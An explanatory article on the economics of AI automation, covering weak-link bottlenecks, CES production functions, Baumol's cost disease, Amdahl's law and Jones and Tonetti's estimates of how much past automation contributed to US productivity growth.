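# Full Substitution for Human Labor and the Weakest-Link Bottleneck in Automation

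## What would it mean for AI to replace human workers fully?

Full substitution for human labor means that machines can do all or nearly all the tasks that employers pay people to do, at acceptable quality and cost. Under partial substitution, which is the familiar condition, machines do some tasks and people are still needed for the rest. Some economists and AI researchers expect the two to affect economic growth very differently. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. On this view, growth will stay near that rate even with AI as long as some essential work still needs a person. Economists call such work a weak link because its scarce or slow supply limits total output.

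Accounting shows the difference within one office. A staff accountant reconciles accounts (checks that two records match and explains any gap), posts transactions, compares spending with the budget and works out what the company owes but has not yet paid. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) test AI models on this kind of work, which they say makes up most of a bookkeeper's or staff accountant's job.

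Software already does part of an accountant's job. Choi and Xie studied a tool that classifies transactions, summarizes contracts and flags anomalies. Accountants who used it moved about 8.5 percent of their time (some three and a half hours of a 40-hour week) from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks, according to MIT Sloan, and they closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. People still had to supervise the software and handle unusual cases. Choi and Xie concluded that AI "augments, rather than replaces, human judgment", CFO Dive reports.

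If a far better tool did 90 percent of an accountant's work, measured in hours, at almost no cost, an accountant who used to handle five clients could handle fifty. However fast the tool became, the remaining 10 percent would still take the accountant's time, so a fifty-first client would have to wait for another accountant. A system that fully replaced the accountant would also phone the supplier about a missing invoice, learn which client always pays late, and finish the monthly close with nobody checking. The firm could then take on the fifty-first client by adding computing power, without adding a person.

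### The argument, step by step

The case for treating full substitution as the point where AI breaks with the past goes like this:

1. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and the tasks complement one another: a lot of one is worth little without the others.
2. Earlier tools took over only some of those tasks.
3. People went on doing the remaining tasks at something like human speed, and those tasks capped what the tools could add.
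4. A system that can do nearly all the tasks removes the cap.
5. So AI departs from the record of earlier tools only when it reaches that point.

Much of the formal support comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They describe automation as switching a task from labor to capital, with gains that come afterward because a rapidly improving machine has replaced slowly improving people. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Yet the scarcest task limits total output. In their simulation of explosive growth, the explosion comes only after the last weak links are gone.

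The tasks that people still had to do limited the gains from automation, but those gains were still large. Jones and Tonetti credit automation with most US productivity growth since 1950. However, no wave of partial substitution permanently raised growth above its trend.

The weakest part of the conclusion is the word "only." In the same simulations, growth picks up well before the last task is automated, though very slowly, and Jones requires automating "the vast majority" of weak links, not all of them. This looser condition might be the right one because, in the accounting office, one accountant can serve ten times as many clients when 90 percent of the work is automated, and a hundred times as many at 99 percent. The limit rises steeply as the remaining work shrinks, so there may be no sharp point at which the old record ends.

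### The terms the argument uses

A task is one activity within a job or production process, and it stays the same task when the method changes. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling the soil, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

Whether a machine takes over a task depends on cost as well as ability. Suppose a clerk who earns $30 an hour posts 100 invoices an hour, and a program that costs $10 an hour posts 50. The program is slower, but it costs 20 cents per invoice and the clerk costs 30, so the firm switches. In Jones and Tonetti's notation, capital takes the task when ψk/r ≥ ψℓ/w, where each ψ is the output of one unit of capital or labor, r is the rental price of the machine and w is the wage. Reliability affects the decision in the same way. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), firms rationally automate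 only part of the work when full automation is costly or unreliable, and they move people to the activities around it. A system that can sometimes do a whole job may therefore still be used for only part of it.

Substitutes can replace one another, as the clerk and the program can. Complements are inputs that people need together, like a tilled field and seed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labor and capital are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks themselves are complements. A tractor can therefore displace a farmhand at tilling while making the same farmhand more valuable at planting.

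The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If posting invoices becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to checking them, and firms respond with 3 percent more posting for each unit of checking, σ is about 0.3. At zero, the proportions never change (for example, a car needs one steering wheel whatever steering wheels cost), and at very high values the two are practically interchangeable. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1 across tasks, and the weak-link argument depends on that being correct.

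A cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to a task or input. In the invoice example, the price of posting fell 10 percent while its relative quantity rose only 3 percent, so posting now takes a smaller share of the firm's spending. In this way, a technology can become very cheap and make up little of total spending. Jones points out that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist's commentary on Jones's essay, puts software spending at about 2 percent of the US economy. A 10 percent fall in the price of software would therefore save roughly 0.2 percent of GDP.

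Growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, is the output growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. Suppose a bakery spends 60 percent of its costs on wages and 40 percent on equipment. In one year it uses 1 percent more labor and 2 percent more equipment, and bakes 2.4 percent more bread. Labor accounts for 0.6 points of that growth and equipment for 0.8. The remaining 1.0 point is TFP growth, which might come from a better recipe or less waste. When a machine takes over a task and then keeps improving, the improvement raises TFP, which is why economists look to TFP for the effects of AI.

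### How much work counts as all of it?

People use "replacing workers" to mean at least three things. The narrowest is automating one whole job, such as accounting. Benchek and colleagues cite a figure of around $700 billion a year for accounting revenue worldwide, which is well under 1 percent of world output. A firm that fully replaced its accountants would remove the human bottlenecks from its bookkeeping but not from the rest of its business.

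A wider definition covers all work done at a computer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay on the near future of AI, predicts systems that can automate all cognitive jobs, which it defines as "all jobs that could be done remotely". Jones's category of cognitive tasks is somewhat broader, since teachers and nurses also do cognitive work in person. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent, or about nine years of ordinary growth. This would be a very large one-time gain, but growth could stay on its old trend if the gain were spread over a few decades.

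Full replacement in the broadest sense also includes physical work, which Jones assigns to AI combined with advanced robots. Human labor stops limiting output entirely only in this case. Other limits remain, since AI will not create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist observes.

None of these scopes has a fixed boundary. Machines now do some of the non-routine tasks that economists long assumed they could not. Daniel Susskind's *What Will Remain for People to Do*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes starting from "task encroachment", in which machines gradually and unpredictably take over more of what people do. On this account, any list of tasks that will stay human is provisional, and so is any date by which machines will do them all.

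### From chatbot to drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in a June 2024 essay. The leading models were then chatbots, and Aschenbrenner thought they were already intelligent enough to do a decent part of many people's jobs but were held back by other limitations. Aschenbrenner called removing these limitations "unhobbling". The simplest example is letting a model work through a math problem in steps instead of answering immediately. Further training after the initial run, along with better tools and surrounding software, had raised one GPT-4 base model's score from 5 percent to nearly 40 percent on a set of tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Aschenbrenner thought three more gains of this kind would turn the chatbot into something that could work like a colleague.

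One obstacle was onboarding. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes after arrival, with no knowledge of the company's documents, people or code. He expected that models able to take in very long texts could be brought up to speed much as a person is. In January 2026, the software engineer ezyang (2026) still considered continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, an unsolved problem. ezyang added that a model cannot have the experience of releasing a feature until it has released one, however long that takes, so some of what makes a colleague useful can be learned only as fast as the business operates.

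Models in 2024 also lacked time to think. They could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, the word fragments in which they read and write. At 100 tokens a minute, Aschenbrenner's rough rate for human thought, that is a few minutes of work, while millions of tokens would be months. This gap has narrowed a great deal. Benchek and colleagues allow a model up to 5 million tokens on a single bookkeeping task. If a tenth of those are the model's own output, as the team assumes when budgeting costs, the allowance is about two working weeks at Aschenbrenner's rate. The best of their nine models still met only 56.4 percent of the grading criteria, so more time to think is not enough by itself for a model to do an accountant's work.

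The last was using a computer as a person does, with video calls, email, shared documents and ordinary applications. Aschenbrenner called this the most straightforward of the gains, and it has largely gone as expected. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, launched in January 2026, works in a user's local files and applications and can directly control the mouse and keyboard where no other connection exists, as One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* describes.

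Together, these gains were supposed to produce an agent that could join a company, learn how it operates, message colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a large project. Aschenbrenner thought this strikingly plausible by 2027, but acknowledged that the uncertainty was large and that progress might stall at "expert chatbots".

The essay also gives a reason, separate from the weak-link argument, to expect a sudden jump. Weaker systems take a lot of tedious work to fit into a company, because someone has to redesign the workflow around them. A drop-in worker needs far less of this. Companies may still be fitting in the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrives, so that much of the economic value comes at once, in what Aschenbrenner calls a "sonic boom". This would happen even if tasks were easy substitutes for one another, since the obstacle is the work of reorganizing.

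Aschenbrenner, though, disagrees with the five-step argument about the need for full substitution. Robotics may take longer, and regulation may slow AI in medicine and law, but he claims that automating AI research is enough, because automated researchers would then clear the remaining bottlenecks. If he is right, the threshold that matters is automating a single occupation.

### Is "worker" the right picture?

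Some critics object to picturing AI as a humanlike worker. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2023) calls it a mistake to frame intelligence as a property of mind-like systems, and argues that a single powerful agent looks harder and riskier to build than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones. Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes the rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) objects to calling AI a "collaborator" on similar grounds and prefers "tool" or "instrument" as more accurate and fairer.

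History gives the objection some weight. *Building AI Research Fleets* (Goldhaber and Hoogland, 2025) points out that industrialization broke the craftsman's work into specialized, repeatable steps along an assembly line rather than producing mechanical craftsmen. Trading went the same way, from individual traders to a mix of bots, engineers and quantitative analysts. A commenter on the essay went further, arguing that companies create roles because they expect people to fill them, so asking for an AI that fits the role confuses the organization's habits with what it needs done.

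This does little to weaken the weak-link argument, which is about tasks and doesn't assume that a single machine replaces each worker. If a hundred narrow programs together do everything the accountant did, the fifty-first client gets served. The distinction between one system and many does matter for measurement, because a test of whether one system can fill one job could miss substitution that happens when work is reorganized so that the job no longer exists.

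Dwarkesh Patel thinks "worker" is misleading for the opposite reason, that it understates what AI could do. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, a speculative essay that Patel gives only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right, AI employees differ from human ones mainly because firms can copy them. A company with one outstanding AI engineer could run a million copies for the price of the computing power and pool what they all learn. Human skill takes decades to train and cannot be duplicated. If Patel is right about copying, AI that can do the whole job would not only change labor costs but also let the supply of skilled labor grow as fast as firms could add chips.

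## Why can one unautomated task hold back total output?

A firm that ran a million copies of its best engineer would have all the engineering it could use, so its output would be limited by the tasks the copies could not do. Economists worked out this logic long before anyone applied it to AI, while trying to explain why concerts and schooling keep getting more expensive and why poor countries stay poor.

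### Where the idea comes from

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, by the economist William Baumol (1967), splits the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of labor rises at a steady rate r in one sector and never rises in the other. Baumol's extreme example of the stagnant sector is a horn quintet. A half-hour piece takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labor, and nobody wants them to play it faster. Because workers can change jobs, wages in the two sectors move together. If factory productivity and wages both rise 2 percent a year, the factory's cost per item stays flat, but the quintet has to pay higher wages for the same amount of music. The cost of a performance therefore rises 2 percent a year, which doubles it in 35 years, and it keeps rising without limit.

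The effect on the whole economy depends on how buyers respond. If they keep spending the same fraction of their money on each sector, the stagnant sector's output shrinks toward nothing relative to the other's. Baumol thought this had nearly put an end to the large, stately house. If buyers instead keep the two outputs in fixed proportion, workers have to keep moving into the stagnant sector and growth falls toward zero. The economy's growth rate in Baumol's model is then r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is the fast sector's annual productivity growth rate, t is time in years and K is the starting ratio of stagnant-sector to fast-sector workers. With r at 2 percent and workers evenly split at the start, growth begins at 1 percent a year and falls to about 0.24 percent after a century.

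Baumol did not try to document his examples, and one of them fits later data poorly. He held that an activity's technology largely determines which sector it belongs to, and he put retailing in the slow sector. But in the data that Jones and Tonetti use, retail TFP grew 1.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, as fast as in car manufacturing. Productivity in services is also hard to measure, as *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a review of the theory and later evidence, discusses. So the mechanism can be right even if a particular list of slow activities is wrong.

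*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models mistakes instead of speed. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one type, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill at a task, q, is the expected fraction of its full value that the product keeps when that worker does the task. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. If workers do ten tasks at 99 percent each, the product keeps about 90 percent of its value. At 95 percent, it keeps about 60 percent.

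No q can exceed 1, so the quality of the whole can't exceed that of its worst part. If machines do nine tasks flawlessly and a person does the tenth at 0.5, half the value is lost. Adding workers within one production chain doesn't make up for low quality, since Kremer assumes that a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Kremer wanted to explain how small gaps in skill might produce enormous gaps in income between countries. His model also fits smaller facts. For example, secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks, which fits the model because its best workers end up working together. Kremer accepted that each of these patterns could have other causes, so they make the theory plausible but don't test it. The same multiplication applies to damage. In his essay on AI, Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks,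 because someone using powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab would need to break only one link.

Kremer's case is extreme. A later paper, Jones's *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), used a more flexible formula, in which the strength of the complementarity can vary, and applied it to the goods that firms buy from one another. When the complementarity is strongest, output equals the smallest of the inputs. Even with weaker complementarity, a missing input can hold back production. An instruction manual for making socks is of little use to a factory that can't import knitting machines or rely on its electricity. Jones concluded that a development reform that repairs one or two weak links may barely raise output, since the others still limit it. This would explain why no country has found a single reform that ends poverty.

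### The production function

Jones's formula, which Jones and Tonetti now apply to automation, is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For n tasks it is:

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, Y₁ is the output of the first task, α₁ is the weight on that task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a continuous range of tasks and add a multiplier for general productivity, but neither changes the argument.

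The sign of ρ matters most. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, it is −7/3. A negative power turns large numbers into small ones, so as the output of one task grows without limit, its term in the sum shrinks to zero, and the other terms keep total output finite. As the output of one task falls to zero, its term grows without limit. Because the outer exponent, 1/ρ, is also negative, total output then falls to zero, and in this sense every task is essential.

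Suppose two tasks have equal weights and one unit of each is done, so that total output is 1. If the first task rises to 100 units and the second stays at one, total output rises to only 1.35 at σ = 0.3. It rises to 10 at σ = 1, where the formula becomes a geometric average, and to about 30 at σ = 2. If the first task stops altogether while the second stays at one unit, total output falls to 0.25 at σ = 2 and to 0 at σ = 0.3.

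Aghion, Jones and Jones connect the formula to Baumol's cost disease in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Automated tasks become plentiful and cheap, while the tasks people still do become relatively expensive and take up much of total spending. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### What is infinite productivity at some tasks worth?

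Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks. The gain in total output depends on σ and on the cost share of those tasks, s. In a competitive market, a task's cost share equals its term's share of the sum in the brackets, so the gain takes three steps to derive:

1. Before automation, all the terms add up to Y^ρ. The tasks that machines are about to take over contribute a fraction s of this, and the other tasks contribute 1 − s.
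2. Infinite output makes the automated terms vanish. If nothing else changes, the sum falls to (1 − s)Y^ρ.
3. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the new output, (1 − s)^(1/ρ) × Y. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), total output has grown by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for 2 percent of GDP. Infinite productivity at everything software now does would raise GDP by 2 percent if σ = 0.5. If σ = 0.3, the gain would be about 0.9 percent, or roughly five months of ordinary growth.

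They then consider all cognitive work. Labor receives around two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3 the gain is 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19. The 19 percent figure in the previous section comes from this calculation, although Jones and Tonetti's paper prints it as 18. At σ = 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at σ = 0.75 output more than triples. The conclusion is therefore very sensitive to σ, and estimates of σ come later.

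This result depends little on the assumption of infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks raises GDP by 14 percent, and a tenfold increase raises it by 18.9 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for an infinite increase. Once machines are several times faster than the people they replaced, further speed adds almost nothing to GDP until they take over other tasks. Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

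### What happens when the freed workers move?

The derivation's second step, "if nothing else changes", makes the large assumption that the remaining tasks produce exactly what they did before. In the cognitive case, this amounts to assuming that half the workforce stops working. Nobody who used to write contracts or reconcile accounts moves into nursing or construction, although those tasks now limit output.

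If labor is instead the only input and anyone can do any task, tasks with a cost share of s employ a fraction s of all workers. When machines take over those tasks, the whole workforce can move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and produces 1/(1 − s) times as much. That multiplies the earlier gain by 1/(1 − s), and because σ/(1 − σ) + 1 equals 1/(1 − σ), the total gain becomes (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)). The same exponent appears in the model of Aghion and colleagues, where automation concentrates a fixed amount of labor on fewer tasks and so makes labor more productive.

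The two assumptions give very different answers. These are calculations from the two formulas at σ = 0.3, with starting output equal to 1:

| Cost share of automated tasks | Output if the remaining tasks don't expand | Output if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

In both columns, most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent of the work. Automating the first half yields about 6 percent of the gain from automating 99 percent if the remaining tasks don't expand, and only about a quarter of 1 percent if workers move to those tasks. Going from 95 to 99 percent doubles output in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second.

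The right-hand column also shows that partial substitution can raise output substantially. At 90 percent automation, people still do a tenth of the work, yet output is 27 times higher. If the change took thirty years, output would grow about 11 percent a year. With the remaining tasks held fixed, it would grow about 3.3 percent a year over the same period.

The cognitive case gives some idea of which column is nearer the truth, because it includes inputs other than labor. Suppose that cognitive workers, other workers and capital each account for a third of costs, that the two groups of workers earn the same wage, and that all the cognitive workers move to the other jobs while the capital stays where it is. The number of people doing the remaining work doubles, and at σ = 0.3 GDP rises by about 48 percent, compared with 19 percent if they don't move. The gain is well short of the 78 percent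 that the all-labor formula gives for a one-third share, because capital now limits output too.

Jones's earlier work on poor countries points the same way. Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of the products of ten sectors, nine with a productivity of 1 and one with a productivity of 0.1. If each sector gets a tenth of the workers, output is 0.1, the level of the weakest. If workers can move, a little over half of them end up in the weak sector and output is about 0.53. Jones found that this movement offset much of the harm from weak links. In his main comparison of a rich and a poor country, the trade in goods between firms multiplied the income gap by 5.5 when inputs were moderately easy to substitute (an elasticity of 1) and by 6.8 when they were almost impossible to substitute. He remarks that the difference is much smaller than the weak-link intuition might suggest.

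But moving people to new work is slow, and some of them won't be good at it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a version in which workers switch tasks without friction, and describes that version as a relatively aggressive estimate of how fast AI would affect the economy. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. A laid-off financial analyst might learn any of these, but not within a month, and perhaps not well. The left-hand column is probably the better guide over a few years, though outcomes should move some way toward the right-hand column over a few decades.

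Jones and Tonetti use the smaller exponent for an economy in which 5 percent of tasks can never be automated. They put the gain from infinitely automating the other 95 percent at 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3. But in the special case where people are equally good at every task, their expression for labor productivity has the larger exponent and gives 72. That is too high for the actual economy, where machines already do much of the work and automation would free fewer workers. Still, 3.6 is low for a long-run estimate because it leaves out the movement of labor that the rest of their model allows.

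### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met the same limit in the 1960s, when some hoped to build faster machines by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, objected that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were data management, which computers apparently had to do in sequence. Special-purpose machines might cut this share by half, but were unlikely to cut it to a third. On those figures, no number of extra processors could raise throughput more than five to seven times.

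Amdahl's law gives the speedup from N processors as 1/((1 − p) + p/N), where p is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). If 90 percent of a program can run in parallel, the limit is a tenfold speedup. Likewise, the accountant in the earlier example could serve ten times as many clients when software did 90 percent of the work.

Amdahl's law is a special case of the formula in which workers move between tasks. A program needs its steps in fixed proportions, so σ is zero, and a processor that finishes one step can start the next. With σ at zero, the gain (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)) reduces to 1/(1 − s). When s is 50, 90, 95 and 99 percent, the limits are 2, 10, 20 and 100, which fall between the two columns of the table. They are lower than the right-hand column because an economy with σ = 0.3 can shift its proportions slightly toward whatever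 has become cheap.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the part of a job that needs human thought because it is too new for the agents corresponds to the sequential steps. Adding agents can also create overhead. The paper cites Brooks's law from software engineering, under which communication overhead grows with the square of the number of people on a late project.

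Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. As *The Novelty Bottleneck* notes, Gustafson's law (1988) instead assumes that people with more processors take on bigger problems in the same time. The sequential part of a program often grows little as the problem grows, so it becomes a shrinking fraction of the work. An economy can do something similar if people shift toward products that need little of the scarce human input. For example, AI agents might write much more routine software while the supply of novel ideas stays about the same. How much this helps depends on σ.

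Amdahl did not think the sequential fraction was permanent either. He acknowledged that engineers had cleared one obstacle after another, and said only that it was difficult to foresee how they would clear the next.

People also dispute whether Amdahl's law, which is about programs, applies to economies. The post *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* objects that an economy has many routes to the same end, while a program runs through its steps in order. A commenter replied that a large economy is so densely connected that treating it as a single system is a good first approximation, and that most of the connections lead back to labor. If the number of factories, trains and mines doubled overnight, there would not be enough workers to run them. This reply holds as long as machines need operators. Where a firm can do without people completely, Amdahl's limit no longer applies to what it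 produces that way.

### Why growth slows as the fast tasks get cheaper

The gains described so far are one-time jumps, but Baumol was concerned with what happens year by year. In the CES formula, growth in total output is the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by cost share. With σ below 1, a task that improves faster than the others loses cost share, as invoice posting did in the earlier example.

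Take two groups of tasks that start with equal cost shares. The output of one grows 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, while the output of the other never grows, and no labor or capital moves between them. At σ = 0.3, the calculation runs as follows:

| Year | Output of fast group | Fast group's cost share | Growth of total output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
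| 5 | 1.6 | 24% | 2.4% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 9% | 0.9% | 1.29 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.34 |

After ten years the fast group produces 2.7 times as much, but its price relative to the slow group has fallen by 96 percent, so its share of spending has dropped from 50 percent to about 9. Growth in total output has slowed from 5 percent a year to under 1, although the machines are improving as quickly as they were at the start. Even infinite productivity at half of all tasks would raise total output to only 1.35 times its starting level, and output has already covered most of that distance.

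Growth fades much more slowly if workers can move between the two groups. If labor is the only input and people shift freely, the fast group still has a third of spending after ten years, and the economy is still growing at 3.3 percent. Growth takes about 31 years to fall below 1 percent, instead of a little over nine, and the ceiling on output is 2.7 instead of 1.35. Growth still dies out, because in this example the set of tasks that machines improve never expands.

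## Why has past automation left growth on a steady trend?

Growth in that example dies out because machines never take on new tasks. In the US economy, machines have kept taking on new tasks, and growth has neither died out nor sped up. Jones's chart shows that income per person has stayed close to a line rising 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century. The Great Depression pulled income well below the line, but income recovered during and after the Second World War.

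In the simplest economic model of automation, where σ is 1, growth rises as machines take over more tasks. Income per person grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of technical progress and α is both the share of tasks that machines do and capital's share of income. If growth is 2 percent when machines do a third of all tasks, it should be about 7 percent when they do 81 percent. Jones and Tonetti put the automated share of tasks in US business at roughly those levels in 1950 and 2023. Yet growth stayed near 2 percent, and capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. In slides for a 2025 talk at the Hoover Institution, Jones called the simple model hard to reconcile with the twentieth century for this reason.

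### How fast did machines improve?

Jones and Tonetti's explanation starts from official statistics for the whole US private business sector (1950 to 2023), agriculture (1950 to 2021), and four industries (1987 to 2017). The figures here come from the March 2026 version of their paper, which they label preliminary.

TFP in private business grew 1.2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti split this into growth in the effectiveness of labor, at 2.3 percent a year, and growth in the effectiveness of capital, at −1.0 percent. Capital seems to have become less effective during decades when computers became millions of times faster. They attribute this to automation, which spreads the available machines over more tasks, so that each task gets fewer machines, and concentrates workers on fewer tasks, so that each task gets more workers. To measure how quickly machines and people improved at a given task,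 they have to remove the effect of this reallocation.

The calculation requires an assumption about which tasks machines take over first. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks have, on average, higher than average labor costs. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines and vice versa. People evolved over millions of years to walk and see, but not to play chess. Tasks that people do slowly need more workers, which makes them expensive, and they also tend to be easy for machines. The assumption is plausible but has obvious exceptions, such as nursing, which takes a great deal of labor and is still done by people. If machines had mostly taken over tasks that used little labor, the calculation would overstate how fast machines improved.

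Jones and Tonetti also needed an estimate of the pace of automation, which no statistical agency publishes. They considered hiring research assistants to search industry histories, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period. It then estimated how much of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals. Averaged over the tasks, the automated share in private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. These figures imply that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people were still doing each year.

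The rest is arithmetic, with σ at 0.3:

1. Labor's effectiveness grew 2.3 percent a year.
2. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points.
3. That leaves about −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks, together with any general improvement in how businesses run.
4. Since TFP grew 1.2 percent, machines must have supplied about 1.3 points. They do tasks that make up 35 percent of costs, so they must have improved roughly 3.6 points a year faster than people.

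Under the assumption about labor costs, −0.1 is a maximum and 3.6 a minimum. The conclusion that people hardly improved in seventy years leaves out the gains from schooling, which the official figures already count separately as better-quality labor. Jones and Tonetti also think that today's college graduate would probably not be much better than a graduate of 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

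### Why the switch adds nothing and the years after it add a lot

If the clerk posts invoices for 30 cents each and the cost of using a program falls gradually from 40 cents to 30, the firm switches when the two costs meet and saves nothing that day. The whole saving comes after the switch, as the program gets cheaper. Ten years later the program might cost 5 cents an invoice, while a clerk would still cost at least 30. Jones and Tonetti prove that the same holds for the economy as a whole. At the moment a task is automated, doing it either way costs the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP.

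The proof assumes that machines improve smoothly. If the first usable program costs 20 cents an invoice, the firm immediately saves 10 cents on each one. A technology that was already well ahead of people at many tasks when it arrived would produce this kind of gain across the economy.

The share of growth that automation explains depends on how much of the later improvement one credits to it. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms such as Apple and Google. New firms account for almost none of it if only a firm's first year counts, and nearly all of it if everything done by firms founded since 1900 counts.

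Their preferred measure is a thought experiment that holds the set of automated tasks fixed at its 1950 level but lets machines keep improving at those tasks as fast as they actually did. The machines become so cheap that capital's share of income drops from 35 percent to practically zero, and further improvement has almost no effect on growth, as happened with the fast group of tasks in the previous section's table. TFP growth falls by at least 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points, or 87 percent. Over the 73 years, TFP would have risen by about 12 percent instead of 140 percent.

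The same calculation for separate industries gives smaller numbers:

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over people, in points per year (minimum) | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in the first year (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
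| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

Losses build up over time, so a freeze in 1987 causes smaller losses than one in 1950. Farming loses little because capital earns about two-thirds of its income, and that share takes longer to shrink. TFP grew far faster in computers than anywhere else in the table, but new automation accounts for as little as a fifth of that growth. Most of the rest could have come from general improvements such as better designs, which the model does not explain.

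Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. That is close to the March figures for cars, retail and software.

This accounting also gives a reason for the steady trend. Better machines push capital's share of income down, and newly automated tasks push it back up. Jones and Tonetti credit a 2024 paper by Benjamin Jones and Liu with showing that these forces can balance, keeping growth steady while automation is still far from complete. They have roughly balanced in the United States since 1950. Machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers on tasks that make up about a third of costs. This adds about 1.3 points to annual growth, whether the tasks are threshing grain or booking flights.

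Nothing guarantees the balance, however. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, automation speeds up and growth slowly accelerates. They also acknowledge a limit of the thought experiment, which assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could have used them for anything new, although inventors would presumably have put their effort elsewhere.

### How much do the results depend on the assumptions?

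With σ at 0.1, the growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 falls from 87 percent to 57 percent. With σ at 0.5, it rises to 134 percent, so TFP would have shrunk. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the slides for a January conference, used 0.5 as the main case and estimated the machines' lead at 5 points a year or more, instead of 3. The main-case σ may have changed again since March. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a July blog post about the paper, quotes a σ of 0.2, which would put the loss between 57 and 87 percent if nothing else changed.

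The estimated pace of automation matters even more. If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. People and general improvements could then explain up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. The March paper doesn't report the loss from freezing automation in this case, but its formula implies a minimum loss of no more than a few percent. In the January slides, with σ at 0.5, halving the pace reduced the loss from 134 percent to 45 percent.

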